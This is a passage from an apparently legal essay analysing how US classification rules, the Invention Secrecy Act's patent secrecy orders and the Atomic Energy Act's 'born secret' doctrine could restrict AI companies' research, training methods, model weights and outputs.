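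A company may also consent. For example, it could sell a finding to the NSA or sign an agreement giving the agency authority over access. Either step would help satisfy the order. The company's employees might still not have signed any agreement with the government, in which case their duty of silence would come from their employment contracts, which the company would normally have to enforce.

### Fundamental research

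President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in 1985, protects much university research from informal secrecy. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and industrial development, whose results usually stay secret for commercial or security reasons.

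Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control over federally funded work, agencies are supposed to use classification, and to consider whether it is needed before awarding the money. They may not otherwise restrict unclassified fundamental research except as statutes provide. An agency therefore shouldn't fund an open university project and then ask that the paper not be published because it has become "sensitive."

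The directive helps a university cryptographer with a federal grant more than it helps OpenAI or Anthropic, which pay for most of their own research and keep much of it proprietary. A company could argue that its published mathematics looks just like fundamental research, but the directive's firm limits concern federal funding. The directive also gives the government no extra power over private work. The Federation of American Scientists has criticized research-security policy for concentrating on universities when the private sector produces most patented or sensitive technologies. In its memo, the Federation calls for better protection of private technology, which would presumably require tools other than this directive.

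### Clearances for AI staff

Geo News notes that the government often requires clearances for private employees doing sensitive work on its behalf but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Under the NSA proposal described earlier, AI researchers might need clearances for sensitive cryptography research even if no agency had ordered it. Executive Order 13526 is a poor basis for that requirement. It directs agencies to establish that someone needs access to classified information before starting the clearance process. It defines a need to know in terms of helping with "a lawful and authorized governmental function," and a company's own research is not obviously such a function.

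The statute on clearances does not authorize the government to classify research it did not fund, either. In the U.S. Code's *Procedures* (2014), Congress told the president to set procedures for access to classified information that bind the executive branch. The statute covers who may see the government's secrets and does not mention who may study mathematics. *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reports that President Trump signed a policy in June 2026 naming the NSA director national manager for national security systems. The policy confirms the agency's role in protecting sensitive government systems but does not give it authority over private laboratories.

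Congress has recently preferred cooperation. A provision of the 2026 defense legislation, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")*, lets the NSA director collaborate with companies on AI security guidance "on a voluntary basis." The provision doesn't forbid clearances, but a company could cite it to argue that Congress knew how to involve the NSA and chose not to give it compulsory powers.

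The NSA could make the requirement binding through a contract for cryptography research, or as a condition of sharing classified information. These opportunities may become more common, because a presidential memo described in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) calls for deeper partnerships between the security agencies and AI companies. For research unconnected with any contract, the government would probably need a new statute. It might try to require clearances for all of a company's cryptographers as a condition of an unrelated contract, but the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) that the government may not use funding to control speech outside the program it funds.

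Foreign researchers would suffer most. Executive Order 12968, which governs clearances, generally allows only American citizens to see classified information. An agency with a compelling reason can give a foreign expert limited access, but only to information it could release to that person's country, and only if investigators can examine the previous 10 years of the person's life. The contractor rules exclude such people from Top Secret and intelligence information, so this exception may be useless for serious code-breaking. The same restrictions apply to permanent residents.

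Suppose a French cryptographer at an American company discovers the attack, and the company then agrees to let the NSA classify it. Her colleagues could no longer discuss it with her, and the company would have to remove her access to the files. She would still know the attack, and if she had signed no government agreement, officials trying to stop her from disclosing it would have to rely mainly on her employment contract, which may be hard to enforce if she moves back to France. Although she would be one of the people best able to explain why the secrecy was unnecessary, she could not use the order's procedure for challenging a classification decision, which is open only to people authorized to hold the information.

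A voluntary scheme would also create legal risks for the company. Federal law restricts hiring and firing on the basis of citizenship, with an exception where a law, executive order or government contract requires it. A company that dismissed a permanent resident merely because the NSA had recommended clearances could not be sure the exception applied. Reassigning her to other research might avoid that problem, but the project would lose her expertise.

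### What the Espionage Act adds

The Espionage Act of 1917 is older than the modern classification system. One of its main provisions makes it a crime to willfully give information "relating to the national defense" to someone not entitled to receive it, if the giver has reason to believe the information could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The provision doesn't require the information to be classified, and its text isn't limited to information the government created. A prosecutor could therefore argue that it covers disclosing a privately developed attack on a cipher that protects military communications.

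The case law makes this argument much weaker. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), an appeals court reversed the conviction of a man who had collected information about the American aircraft industry for a German company. He had used magazines, books and conversations with people in the industry, and the armed forces had not tried to keep the information secret. Later courts have generally required prosecutors to show that the government closely held the information. An AI company's discovery may be closely held, but by the company rather than the government. It is also hard to say who is "not entitled" to receive a private finding. Courts can look to the classification rules for government secrets, but no comparable rules cover private findings, such as a mathematician's own theorem.

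A criminal statute passed in 1951 deals with cryptography. The House Committee on Government Operations describes it as covering the disclosure of classified information about American or foreign government ciphers, with a penalty of up to 10 years in prison. Its subject more closely fits cryptography research the government did not fund, especially if the government uses the same public cipher as everyone else. The statute defines classified information as information an agency has specifically designated for restricted distribution, and it does not repeat the executive order's ownership condition.

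A government lawyer might therefore suggest, on an aggressive reading, that the NSA could designate a private finding and prosecute anyone who published it. According to a 1980 discussion of the NSA's position, the agency itself believed that the criminal statutes applied only to previously classified information. If an agency could make it a crime to publish private mathematics just by labeling it, the NSA would have had little reason to spend those years seeking new powers. A court would also have strong First Amendment reasons to prefer the narrower interpretation.

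### A dangerous method found during a classified test

Government and private information become harder to tell apart when a company tests its model on government secrets. Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' cyber capabilities, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. For example, the NSA might give a laboratory's cleared staff a set of secret problems, including one about a flaw in a military encryption device. The model could solve it by inventing a general method that also breaks a cipher used by banks.

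The government can keep secret the problem, the description of the device and any answer that reveals them. Executive Order 13526 extends classification to work "incorporating, paraphrasing, restating, or generating in new form" information that is already classified. The laboratory cannot avoid secrecy by rewriting its explanation of the method if the method makes sense only as an attack on the military device, or if explaining it would expose the device's flaw.

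If the method instead depends only on public mathematics and reveals nothing about the device, the test agreement becomes crucial. If the agreement gives the government ownership of all results, officials can classify the method. If it doesn't address ownership, the government can argue that the laboratory produced the answer for it, since the NSA set the problem and the model was running only to solve it. The laboratory can reply that it supplied the model, the computers and the new idea, and that the NSA was requesting or paying for a measurement of the model's ability. I expect the government would have a stronger claim to the test record than to the general method. The administration hasn't released its testing framework, so the public can't check how it handles ownership.

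The laboratory might try to separate the method from the test by asking a second team to look for the method independently. This could work if the second team had no access to the secret problems and received no hints from the first. Even an instruction to study a particular cipher could be a hint if nobody had previously suspected a weakness in it. Good records of who knew what, and when, would be valuable evidence. The laboratory would also need to keep the test transcripts out of its training data, or the next version of the model might reproduce classified information for an ordinary user.

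If the second team found the method independently, the government would have little basis for classifying that team's work under the executive order. The cleared researchers might still have to stay silent about the version from the test. A leak of identical information doesn't automatically end secrecy, so they could be unable to discuss a method their colleagues had already published.

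## Issuing a secrecy order on an AI patent application

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defense agency can have the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) withhold a patent and forbid the applicant to disclose the invention, even if the government neither paid for the work nor owns any of it. Congress had allowed such orders during both world wars, and the 1951 Act made the power permanent. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026), a law review article on private inventors, attributes this change to a worry that a peace treaty with Japan would soon end the wartime powers and release the inventions then under order.

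### From filing to secrecy order

A patent application must describe the invention fully enough for a skilled person to make and use it, so an application for a weapon also contains instructions for building one. The USPTO screens every application on arrival, including provisional applications, which are preliminary filings that secure an early filing date. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) quotes a former patent commissioner who said that a few dozen of the roughly 10,000 employees in the commissioner's office do this work.

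The screeners rely mainly on a list of sensitive subjects drawn up with the defense agencies. The latest edition the public can read dates from 1971, and it includes solar generators and inflatable boats as well as chemical warfare agents. Nestor reports that the government released a 2009 edition with almost everything below the broad headings blacked out. An AI company therefore can't look up whether training methods are on the list.

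If disclosure of a private invention "might" harm national security, the commissioner of patents must open the application to inspection by the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and any other defense agency the president designates. Everyone who reads the application must sign for it. The agencies then decide whether disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security," which is a stricter test. The statute, *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* in the U.S. Code, doesn't define that phrase, and the opinion of the agency's head is enough. If an agency notifies the commissioner that the invention meets the test, the commissioner must issue a secrecy order. If the government has a property interest in the invention, the agency's head only has to think that disclosure might do harm.

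The USPTO issues three types of secrecy order. Type I covers technology under export controls and lets the applicant disclose the invention for ordinary business purposes if they follow the export rules. Type II covers classified or classifiable information whose owner has a security agreement with the Department of Defense, and the owner must treat the application like any other classified document. Type III, the general order, forbids disclosure to anyone without the commissioner's written consent, although, according to USPTO's *Secrecy Orders*, it often comes with a permit that relaxes the restriction.

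An AI company with no defense agreement would most likely face a Type III order if its method was sensitive enough to classify. *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (1991), an account on the Federation of American Scientists website, explains that Type III covers information officials would classify for its content but can't, because the government has no known property interest in it. The Act therefore lets the government restrict a company's own discoveries, which the NSA can't classify, but only if the company applies for a patent.

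An order covers the invention "in any form," so it also forbids a conference talk, a blog post or published source code that would reveal the method. Except as the order permits, the applicant may not disclose the invention to anyone who didn't know about it when the order was issued, including its own employees. If an American in the United States already knows about the invention, the applicant must tell that person about the order and the penalties. If a foreign national knows, the applicant must not mention the order to that person and must report to the USPTO the person's name and what they learned.

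This last rule would be awkward for an AI laboratory with many foreign researchers. If a Canadian engineer helped develop the method, her employer would have to report her to the government but could not tell her why she should stop discussing her own work. She would commit no crime under the Act by publishing the method, because the U.S. Code punishes only willful disclosure by someone who knows of the order. As with classification, the company would have to rely on her employment contract to keep her from publishing.

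Anyone who knows about a secrecy order and willfully discloses the invention faces up to two years in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. The commissioner can also treat the application as abandoned, and the applicant then loses the patent and every claim against the government based on the invention.

The Act also stops inventors from avoiding the screening by filing abroad first. Anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a license to seek a foreign patent on it, unless six months have passed since an American filing and no secrecy order is in force. The American filing counts as a request for this license, according to USPTO's *Foreign Filing Licenses*. An inventor who files abroad without a required license can't get a valid American patent, unless the mistake was innocent and the invention isn't sensitive. A willful violation carries the same criminal penalties as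 breaking a secrecy order. Under a Type I order, the inventor can still file in some of the 18 countries that have security agreements with the United States, a group that includes Britain, Germany and Japan.

The USPTO does not show an application to defense agencies if the invention was made outside the United States. A method developed solely by an American company's London office would therefore not go through this review, although Britain has its own patent secrecy rules.

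### Renewal and national emergencies

In peacetime, an order lasts one year. The USPTO must renew it for another year if the agency that requested it determines that the national interest still requires secrecy, and an order can be renewed any number of times.

The one-year limit does not apply in wartime or in some national emergencies. An order in force during a war continues until a year after the fighting ends, and one in force during "a national emergency declared by the President" continues until six months after the emergency ends. In both cases, the agency has no duty to reconsider the order each year, though the commissioner may still lift it if the agency withdraws its objection.

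The emergency clause applied for most of the Act's first three decades. President Truman declared an emergency in December 1950 because of the Korean War, and no later president ended it, so orders stayed in force without annual review. Congress ended powers that rested on old emergencies through the National Emergencies Act of 1976, effective September 1978. The additional six months for secrecy orders ended in March 1979.

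The stronger reading of the clause is that it covers no current secrecy order, although dozens of declared emergencies are in force today, the oldest of which concerns Iran and dates from 1979. Read literally, it would cover every current order, because it refers to any emergency the president has declared. But under the 1976 law, officials may not use a statute's emergency powers until the president has specified that statute, and modern declarations typically cite the law on economic sanctions, not the patent laws. A government lawyer could reply that the clause extends orders automatically and so gives no official a power to use. The government's own practice is evidence against this reply, since USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice published while those emergencies were in force, described orders as lasting one year unless an agency asks for renewal.

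No court appears to have decided the question. A president who wanted to avoid the argument could cite the secrecy provision in a new emergency declaration, about AI or anything else. Agencies would then no longer have to review existing orders each year, even those unrelated to the emergency.

### Appeals and compensation

An applicant who objects to an order first petitions the commissioner to lift it. The USPTO forwards the petition to the defense agency that asked for secrecy, and that agency decides whether to lift the order. If it refuses, the applicant has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The Act does not provide for court review of the order.

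The best ground for a petition to lift a secrecy order is that secrecy would be futile, for example because someone has already published the idea. Applicants can also offer to remove the sensitive passages, if the remaining text still explains how to make the invention. The USPTO expects only about five petitions to lift an order a year, along with 20 requests to modify an order or disclose the invention to particular people. Most applicants probably have little reason to object, since they work for the government or its contractors.

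The Act provides for compensation for the damage an order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. The applicant can claim it once the USPTO gives notice that only the order is holding up the patent. The agency that requested the order may settle the claim. If the agency and the applicant can't agree, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the applicant can sue for the rest in the Court of Federal Claims or a local federal court. An applicant who made no earlier claim can sue after the patent is granted.

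Damages from a secrecy order are hard to prove. Hansen, a patent attorney, points out in the talk *Your patent sucks* (2026) that an invention kept off the market leaves little evidence of what it would have earned. The House Committee on Government Operations concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real."

Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic are an example of inventors who successfully claimed compensation. The Air Force had secrecy orders placed on their patent application for a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. In May 2014 they sued for compensation in *Damnjanovic v. U.S. Air Force*, and also argued that the Act violated the First Amendment by preventing them from describing the invention to potential customers. In September 2015, after the government had lifted the orders, the judge dismissed the free-speech claim because the restriction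 was a past injury, but not the whole case. The government settled that December for $63,000, FAS reports, so the court never ruled on how to value a suppressed invention.

An AI company would have particular trouble showing a large loss from a secrecy order. The order forbids it to disclose a training method but not to use it, so the company could still train models more cheaply than its competitors. Many companies would have kept the method secret anyway. The clearest losses would be license fees from other developers and the cost of restricting which employees could work with the method.

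The company would get no compensation if the method turned out to be unpatentable, because the right to compensation depends on having an application that the USPTO would otherwise grant. The agency can impose secrecy whether or not the method is patentable. This could matter a great deal for mathematics, because American patent law excludes abstract ideas and an examiner might well put a purely mathematical attack on a cipher in that category. Someone who tried to patent the attack could be refused both a patent and compensation and still be barred from publishing it.

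### How many orders there are

According to Hansen, 6,543 secrecy orders were in force at the end of fiscal year 2025. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an online summary that includes later figures, counts 102 new orders and 30 lifted that year. These numbers are consistent with the official total of 6,471 at the end of fiscal year 2024.

The USPTO receives around 600,000 applications a year, so fewer than one in a thousand leads to an order. IPWatchdog gives a figure of about 50 new orders a year, but recent numbers have been higher. FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table of figures from the USPTO, lists the following:

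| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Lifted | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The last column shows "John Doe" orders, which are imposed on people or companies that developed an invention without government support. They made up 76 of the 674 new orders over the five years, or about 11 percent. According to Hansen, there were 18 in 2025, which would be about 18 percent of that year's total. The rest mostly concern work by government laboratories and contractors, so the government is largely restricting disclosure of its own work. FAS's table gives no such breakdown for the thousands of older orders still in force.

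The jump in 2024 came mainly from the Navy, which sponsored 168 new orders, and the Air Force, which sponsored 113. The NSA sponsored two, after none in the previous four years. The table doesn't list the inventions, and no order on an AI model or training method is publicly known. That is weak evidence that none exists, because an order normally prevents the applicant from describing the invention. Related software has been placed under secrecy orders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal that cites the Act as a precedent for controlling AI research, puts the number of orders on cryptography-related patents over the decades in the hundreds.

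### The Davida and Nicolai orders

The best-known secrecy orders concern cryptography. In April 1978 the government issued one to George Davida of the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, who had applied for a patent on an encryption device and would later dissent from the plan for voluntary review. That same month it issued another to Carl Nicolai, a Seattle inventor, and his three partners for the Phasorphone, a cheap scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radios. They had developed it privately and hoped to sell it.

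Davida's university protested publicly, and its chancellor complained to the government. The press covered the dispute, and the order was lifted by mid-June, after less than seven weeks. Nicolai and his partners also went to the press and challenged their order, which lasted until October. Inman, the NSA's director, later said Davida's order had been a bureaucratic mistake, since the material had already appeared in open publications. NSA staff had disagreed about the Phasorphone, and Inman said he had initially chosen to err on the side of security.

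Both orders ended because the inventors protested and the agency could be persuaded that secrecy served little purpose. No court ruled on either one. An order might have stayed in place if the inventor had less support or the NSA considered the discovery truly dangerous.

Inman also drew attention to the Act's main weakness, which is that inventors can avoid a secrecy order by publishing their work instead of applying for a patent. In 1979, meaning to reassure academics, he remarked that if the inventor had published in academic journals instead, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order."

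### A training method from filing to order

Suppose an American company with no defense contracts invents a way to train large models with a tenth of the usual computing power. It wants to license the method to other developers, so it applies for a patent. Under the current rules, the following might happen.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 11, 2027 | The company files its application, which also counts as a request to file abroad. |
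| February 8, 2027 | Screeners refer the application to the Department of Defense. |
| May 10, 2027 | The department finds that disclosure would be detrimental, and the commissioner issues a Type III order. |
| July 11, 2027 | Without the order, the company could now file abroad without a license. |
| September 3, 2027 | The department rejects the company's petition to lift the order. |
| November 2, 2027 | The time for an appeal to the Secretary of Commerce runs out. |
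| May 10, 2028 | The order expires unless the department has asked for renewal. |
| July 11, 2028 | Without the order, the USPTO would publish the application, 18 months after filing. |
| March 2029 | The USPTO finds the method patentable. It withholds the patent, but the company can now claim compensation. |

The Act sets no deadline for the referral, the order, the petition's rejection or the finding of patentability, so any of them could come earlier or later. The USPTO holds back publication while agencies review an application. Under eCFR's *Applications and correspondence involving national security*, this hold lasts at least until the later of six months after filing or three months after referral, which here would be July 11, 2027. The hold would rarely matter, since publication normally takes a year longer than that. Examination would continue even after the order, in a secure location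 and by examiners with security clearances, as USPTO's *Examination of Secrecy Order Cases* describes.

The most important period is the four months between filing and the order, when the Act doesn't stop the company from publishing the method. The hold on publication applies only to the USPTO's publication of the application. AI developers often post a paper soon after securing a filing date, and if this company did so in February, the order in May would achieve almost nothing.

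The company could even publish before filing, because American law gives inventors a year after their own disclosure to apply for a patent. Nestor argues that the America Invents Act, whose main changes took effect in 2013, made this more attractive, because an inventor who publishes early can stop a rival's later publication from defeating the patent. But a company that publishes first may lose its patent rights in countries with stricter rules, such as China and some European countries. Companies that want patents around the world therefore have a strong reason to file before they publish, which makes them the most likely to be affected by the Invention Secrecy Act.

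Whether the Department of Defense would object to a training method is uncertain. Its military value is less obvious than that of a missile defense, since the same method could train a coding assistant or a model that plans cyberattacks. A cheaper method might help foreign competitors catch up with American companies, but the Act refers only to national security. In 2012 the USPTO asked for public comment on whether to bar applications from publication to protect the country's *economic* security, according to FAS's *Invention Secrecy*. Congress has not added economic security to the Act. The Act's standard is undefined, however, so an agency could still argue that leadership in AI is itself a matter of national security.

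### Weights, trade secrets and unpatented papers

The order on the training method would not automatically cover the models the company trains with it. A patent application normally explains how to carry out the training without including the resulting model weights. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without learning how the company trained it, so an open-weight release would usually not reveal the method.

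If the invention were instead a new internal structure for the model, releasing the weights would probably violate the order. Users can't run a model without code that sets out its structure, so the company would have to publish that code too, and the Act forbids disclosure of the invention and of "material information with respect thereto." The government might try to apply the same words to the weights of an ordinary model by arguing that experts could work backward from the weights to the training method, but it would need evidence that they could.

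Secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act don't reach trade secrets, because the Act doesn't require anyone to apply for a patent. Large AI developers already keep many of their best methods secret. They give up the right to stop a rival that discovers the same method independently, but they avoid publishing a description and risking an order. A company that expected secrecy orders on AI would have another reason to keep its methods secret, and the government might then learn less about new methods.

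The Act also does not apply to a researcher who only writes a paper. The foreign filing license requirement covers applications for foreign patents, not journal articles. If a university group independently discovered the same training method and posted it online without seeking a patent, the company's order would not bind the group. The company could then show the paper to the Department of Defense and ask it to lift the order.

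For the same reasons, the Act would have been of little use to the NSA in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to keep their attacks on encryption secret, and neither has announced plans to patent them. If either had wanted to publish, it could have done so without applying for a patent.

### The First Amendment and the choice to seek a patent

A secrecy order forbids speech in advance, under threat of prison, even when the information came entirely from the person it silences. The House committee's 1980 report raised doubts about whether the First Amendment allows this. Frank Cassell, an assistant chancellor at Davida's university, asked at the committee's hearings whether the executive branch should be able to stop a citizen from speaking or publishing in this way.

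The Act also lacks the procedural safeguards that courts expect of a licensing scheme for speech. It sets no deadline for the agency's decision, sends the applicant's petition back to the same agency, and doesn't require the government to justify the order to a judge. Nestor argues that private inventors also get too little notice, because the list of sensitive subjects is secret and the standard application form doesn't explain what might trigger an order.

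Defenders of the Act can reply that applicants choose to seek a patent and have no constitutional right to one. An applicant asks for a temporary monopoly and in return agrees to let the government publish the invention, so on this view the government may decline to publish something dangerous. Anyone who would rather speak freely can give up the patent.

This is a good reason to withhold the patent but a much weaker one for silencing the applicant. The government could refuse to publish an application without forbidding the applicant to lecture on the same subject. The Act doesn't let applicants recover the right to speak by withdrawing their applications. Unlike the CIA officer in *Snepp*, applicants make no promise of secrecy when they file, and many don't know that such orders exist. According to the House committee, an inventor must choose between publishing "without ownership protection"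 and risking government confiscation of the idea. Courts often reject conditions that force people to give up constitutional rights to get a government benefit, though no court has applied that principle to a secrecy order.

Nestor thinks the Act as a whole may well survive a challenge, because some inventions are dangerous enough to justify an order even under the strict test for prior restraints. She thinks an inventor has a better chance of showing that a particular order is unconstitutional. She also relies on *Farag v. DTRA* (2007), in which a man asked for a secrecy order on his own process for enriching uranium and sued when the government refused. The court found the threat of terrorism or nuclear war from someone reading his application "too remote and generalized" to give him standing. Nestor believes this reasoning calls all secrecy orders into question. That seems too strong,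 since the judge was deciding whether the man could sue, not whether an agency could reasonably consider an invention dangerous.

Inventors have difficulty getting a court to decide whether a secrecy order is constitutional. After *Damnjanovic*, they must sue for a declaration while the order is in force, and the government can try to end the case by lifting the order. While the order is in force, the inventor can't describe the invention publicly, and the government may invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of the case or have it dismissed. A closed trial is sometimes possible. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), an appeals court allowed one for an inventor seeking compensation, provided it created no serious risk of revealing military secrets.

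Nestor proposes that Congress let inventors bring a free-speech claim even after an order has ended, and improve the procedures for hearing cases while an invention is still secret. A large AI developer could better afford such a lawsuit than the Damnjanovics could, and its lawyers could more easily obtain security clearances. It would also be less likely to need to sue, because it can keep a method as a trade secret or publish it before applying for a patent.

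## Treating a model or its outputs as nuclear Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act makes information secret because of its subject, so it can apply to a fact that a private researcher discovers alone, and perhaps to one that a company's AI model works out. It doesn't require a patent application, as a secrecy order does, or government ownership or control, as ordinary classification does. However, it covers only nuclear subjects, and the government has almost never tested it in court against someone who refused to cooperate.

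### How the born-secret doctrine arose

The 1954 Act defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy. Special nuclear material is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category.

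Officials drew the born-secret doctrine from this wording. "All data" has no exception for private work, and data that fits the definition is restricted without any official having to decide that it is. A new way of building a nuclear bomb is therefore secret as soon as someone thinks of it. The phrase "born secret" does not appear in the Act. Quist points out in *Security Classification of Information* that the Act doesn't even call Restricted Data classified, although it explains how to declassify it.

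Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the law, in December 1945, would have let basic science circulate freely and restricted only related technical information. His committee struggled to separate the two. Early in 1946 the public learned of Soviet atomic spying in the United States and Canada, and the secretary of war warned the committee that the Espionage Act didn't cover military information discovered by private individuals. The committee gave up the distinction and created the category of Restricted Data.

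At first the government controlled almost all nuclear work, so whether the new category included private research hardly mattered. In July 1947, Attorney General Tom Clark saw "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to include private work, but conceded that this reading had difficulties and suggested adding words such as "whatever the source or origin." Congress never added such words. When it rewrote the law in 1954, it added weapon design to the definition and made declassification easier, but left the question of private research open.

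Doubts about whether the Act covered private research resurfaced inside the government in 1965. Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, argued that controlling such research would have been so drastic a step that Congress would have mentioned it. He also noted that one of the Act's rulemaking powers covered only Restricted Data that a person had "received" through an activity the Act authorized, which does not easily describe a person's own discovery. Franklin Parks, a lawyer at the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge, saw substantial merit in this but replied that Congress had written the original law with an overriding wish to protect the secret of the bomb. The Justice Department eventually accepted a draft rule on private data on condition that it not specifically mention criminal penalties. The commission revised the rule for years but never issued it.

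I think the government has the better textual argument, since "all data" is hard to read as "all government data." But a court today would owe the commission's old interpretation little deference, because *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute authorizes, as Mark and Scher explain.

### Offenses, penalties and injunctions

The main offense, in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, is communicating, transmitting or disclosing any document, plan, model or other item "involving or incorporating Restricted Data." By "model," Congress presumably meant a physical model. The offense applies even if the person obtained the item lawfully. The penalty depends on the person's mental state, as the table shows.

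| Offense | Who can commit it | Mental state | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone | Reason to believe that someone will use the data in one of those ways | 10 years and $50,000 |
| Acquiring it | Anyone | Intent, as in the first row | Life and $100,000 |
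| Altering, hiding or destroying items that contain it | Anyone | Intent, as in the first row | Life and $20,000 |
| Disclosing it to an unauthorized person | Current and former government employees, contractors and licensees, and their staff | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that it is Restricted Data | A fine |

A company that releases a model to make money or help researchers doesn't intend to injure the country, so a prosecutor would have to rely on "reason to believe," which is easier to prove than intent. It is still harder to prove than the Espionage Act's version, because the person must have reason to believe that the data *will* be used harmfully, while the Espionage Act requires only reason to believe that it *could* be.

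The tampering offense, set out in the U.S. Code's *Tampering with Restricted Data*, is unlikely to matter for AI because it concerns items used in nuclear production or research. The offense in the last row, set out in the Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, could matter a good deal because it applies to contractors of any federal agency and the prosecutor doesn't have to show that anyone expected harm. It could cover an AI developer that sells to the government, but would not cover an independent researcher who has never worked for the government.

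Merely possessing Restricted Data is not a crime, as Department of Energy officials told Congress in 1980. They also acknowledged that they couldn't require private researchers to submit their work for review. A developer that suspects its model contains Restricted Data can therefore keep the model while deciding what to do.

If the department believes someone is about to violate the Act, the Attorney General can ask a federal court for an injunction. For model weights, an injunction is more useful than prosecution because it can take effect before anyone downloads a copy. The government used one in 1979 to stop *The Progressive* from publishing its hydrogen bomb article.

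### How the government has handled private nuclear work

In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to remove parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine complied without a court order. According to Quist, it deleted several sentences and destroyed the printing plates for them, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed.

In 1960, several private companies wanted to develop gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The commission feared that centrifuges would let other countries make bomb material in small, easily hidden plants. In 1961 it extended its permit rules to centrifuge research, even by companies that didn't want government data. Later in the decade it asked four companies with permits to stop their research, and all four complied.

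In 1969 KMS Industries, a research company in Michigan, consulted the commission about using lasers to produce nuclear fusion, research that might also have helped weapon designers. The commission handled such cases with unpaid contracts that gave the government a legal basis for controlling the information. Its lawyers had earlier doubted whether it could require anyone to sign one.

The clearest example of the government declaring private information secret involves SILEX, a method of separating isotopes with lasers. Under regulations issued in 1998, only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy could declare privately generated information Restricted Data, and had to do so personally and in writing. The secretary first did this on June 26, 2001, for certain information about SILEX. Quist sees a tension between these regulations and the Act, which makes the data secret without an official's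 decision. The regulations still protected private companies, because they forced a senior official to take responsibility and gave the company a document to challenge.

Inventors can avoid a secrecy order by not seeking a patent, but the Act still requires them to disclose nuclear inventions. They must report to the Department of Energy any invention useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy, such as a better way to enrich uranium, unless they file a patent application, which the department can inspect. If an AI model devised such a process, its developer would have a strong reason to report it, even though Congress wrote the Act with human inventors in mind.

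The best-known private bomb design is by John Aristotle Phillips, who drew it up from public sources in 1976 as a Princeton undergraduate. He wanted to show that the government needed to guard plutonium better. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, repeat a common claim that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. Quist does not mention Phillips in his list of disputes over private Restricted Data, although he includes smaller episodes such as the *Scientific American* deletions. That doesn't disprove the claim, but without a record of an official decision it is best to treat it as unconfirmed. The design could have contained Restricted Data even if no official ever ruled on it, which may be how the story began.

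Phillips's case is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to an AI developer. In the better-documented cases, the government usually got private parties to comply by asking or by offering a contract. Quist, writing in the early 2000s, counted *The Progressive* as the only private party that had refused and ended up in court.

### Whether weights can contain a nuclear secret

Zhang and Henderson argue that if a model on a company's servers answers a user's request with a correct and still secret nuclear weapon design, the reply may well communicate Restricted Data. They argue that this holds even if the model assembled the design from public sources, because a new combination of public facts can reveal something that none of them reveals alone.

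They go further for open-weight models, suggesting that if the public can retrieve nuclear secrets from published weights, the model itself may be born secret from the moment training encoded the information. If the developer can prevent the model from revealing the secrets, perhaps only its outputs would be born secret. Companies can filter the answers of models they host, but keeping a filter on a model that other people run is extremely difficult.

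Publishing a model's weights is riskier than keeping them private, but I think this difference bears more on whether the company has committed an offense than on whether the weights are Restricted Data. A bomb design is Restricted Data even when it is locked in a safe. Likewise, if published weights incorporate Restricted Data, they already did so on the company's private servers. The Act punishes communicating the data, which the company does by publishing the weights. The distinction between the offense and the definition would matter to a company that never releases its weights. If the weights themselves are Restricted Data, the company might violate the Act by sending them to a cloud provider or giving them to an engineer without a clearance, however good its filter is.

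Whether weights incorporate a secret depends partly on how the model produces it. Language models memorize some of their training text. If that text included a leaked weapons report, and the model reproduces the report when a user types its first line, the weights are in effect a copy of the report. A court could easily find that they incorporate Restricted Data.

The government would have a much weaker case if the model had learned only ordinary physics but could derive the same design from it. The design would not exist until the model derived it, just as it doesn't exist in the mind of a physics graduate who could work it out but never has. The government might rely on the broader word "involving," but then a model could become Restricted Data simply by getting better at physics, and a good physics library with a powerful computer would seem to qualify too.

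Agents that use software tools further weaken the connection between the developer and any secret data. A user might download an open-weight model and have it run weapons simulations for a week. Any secret data would first appear on the user's computer, perhaps years after the developer published the weights. The developer would have supplied a powerful tool, but it would be hard to argue that the developer had communicated the results. Zhang and Henderson say that government evaluations should cover systems able to reconstruct nuclear secrets by using tools.

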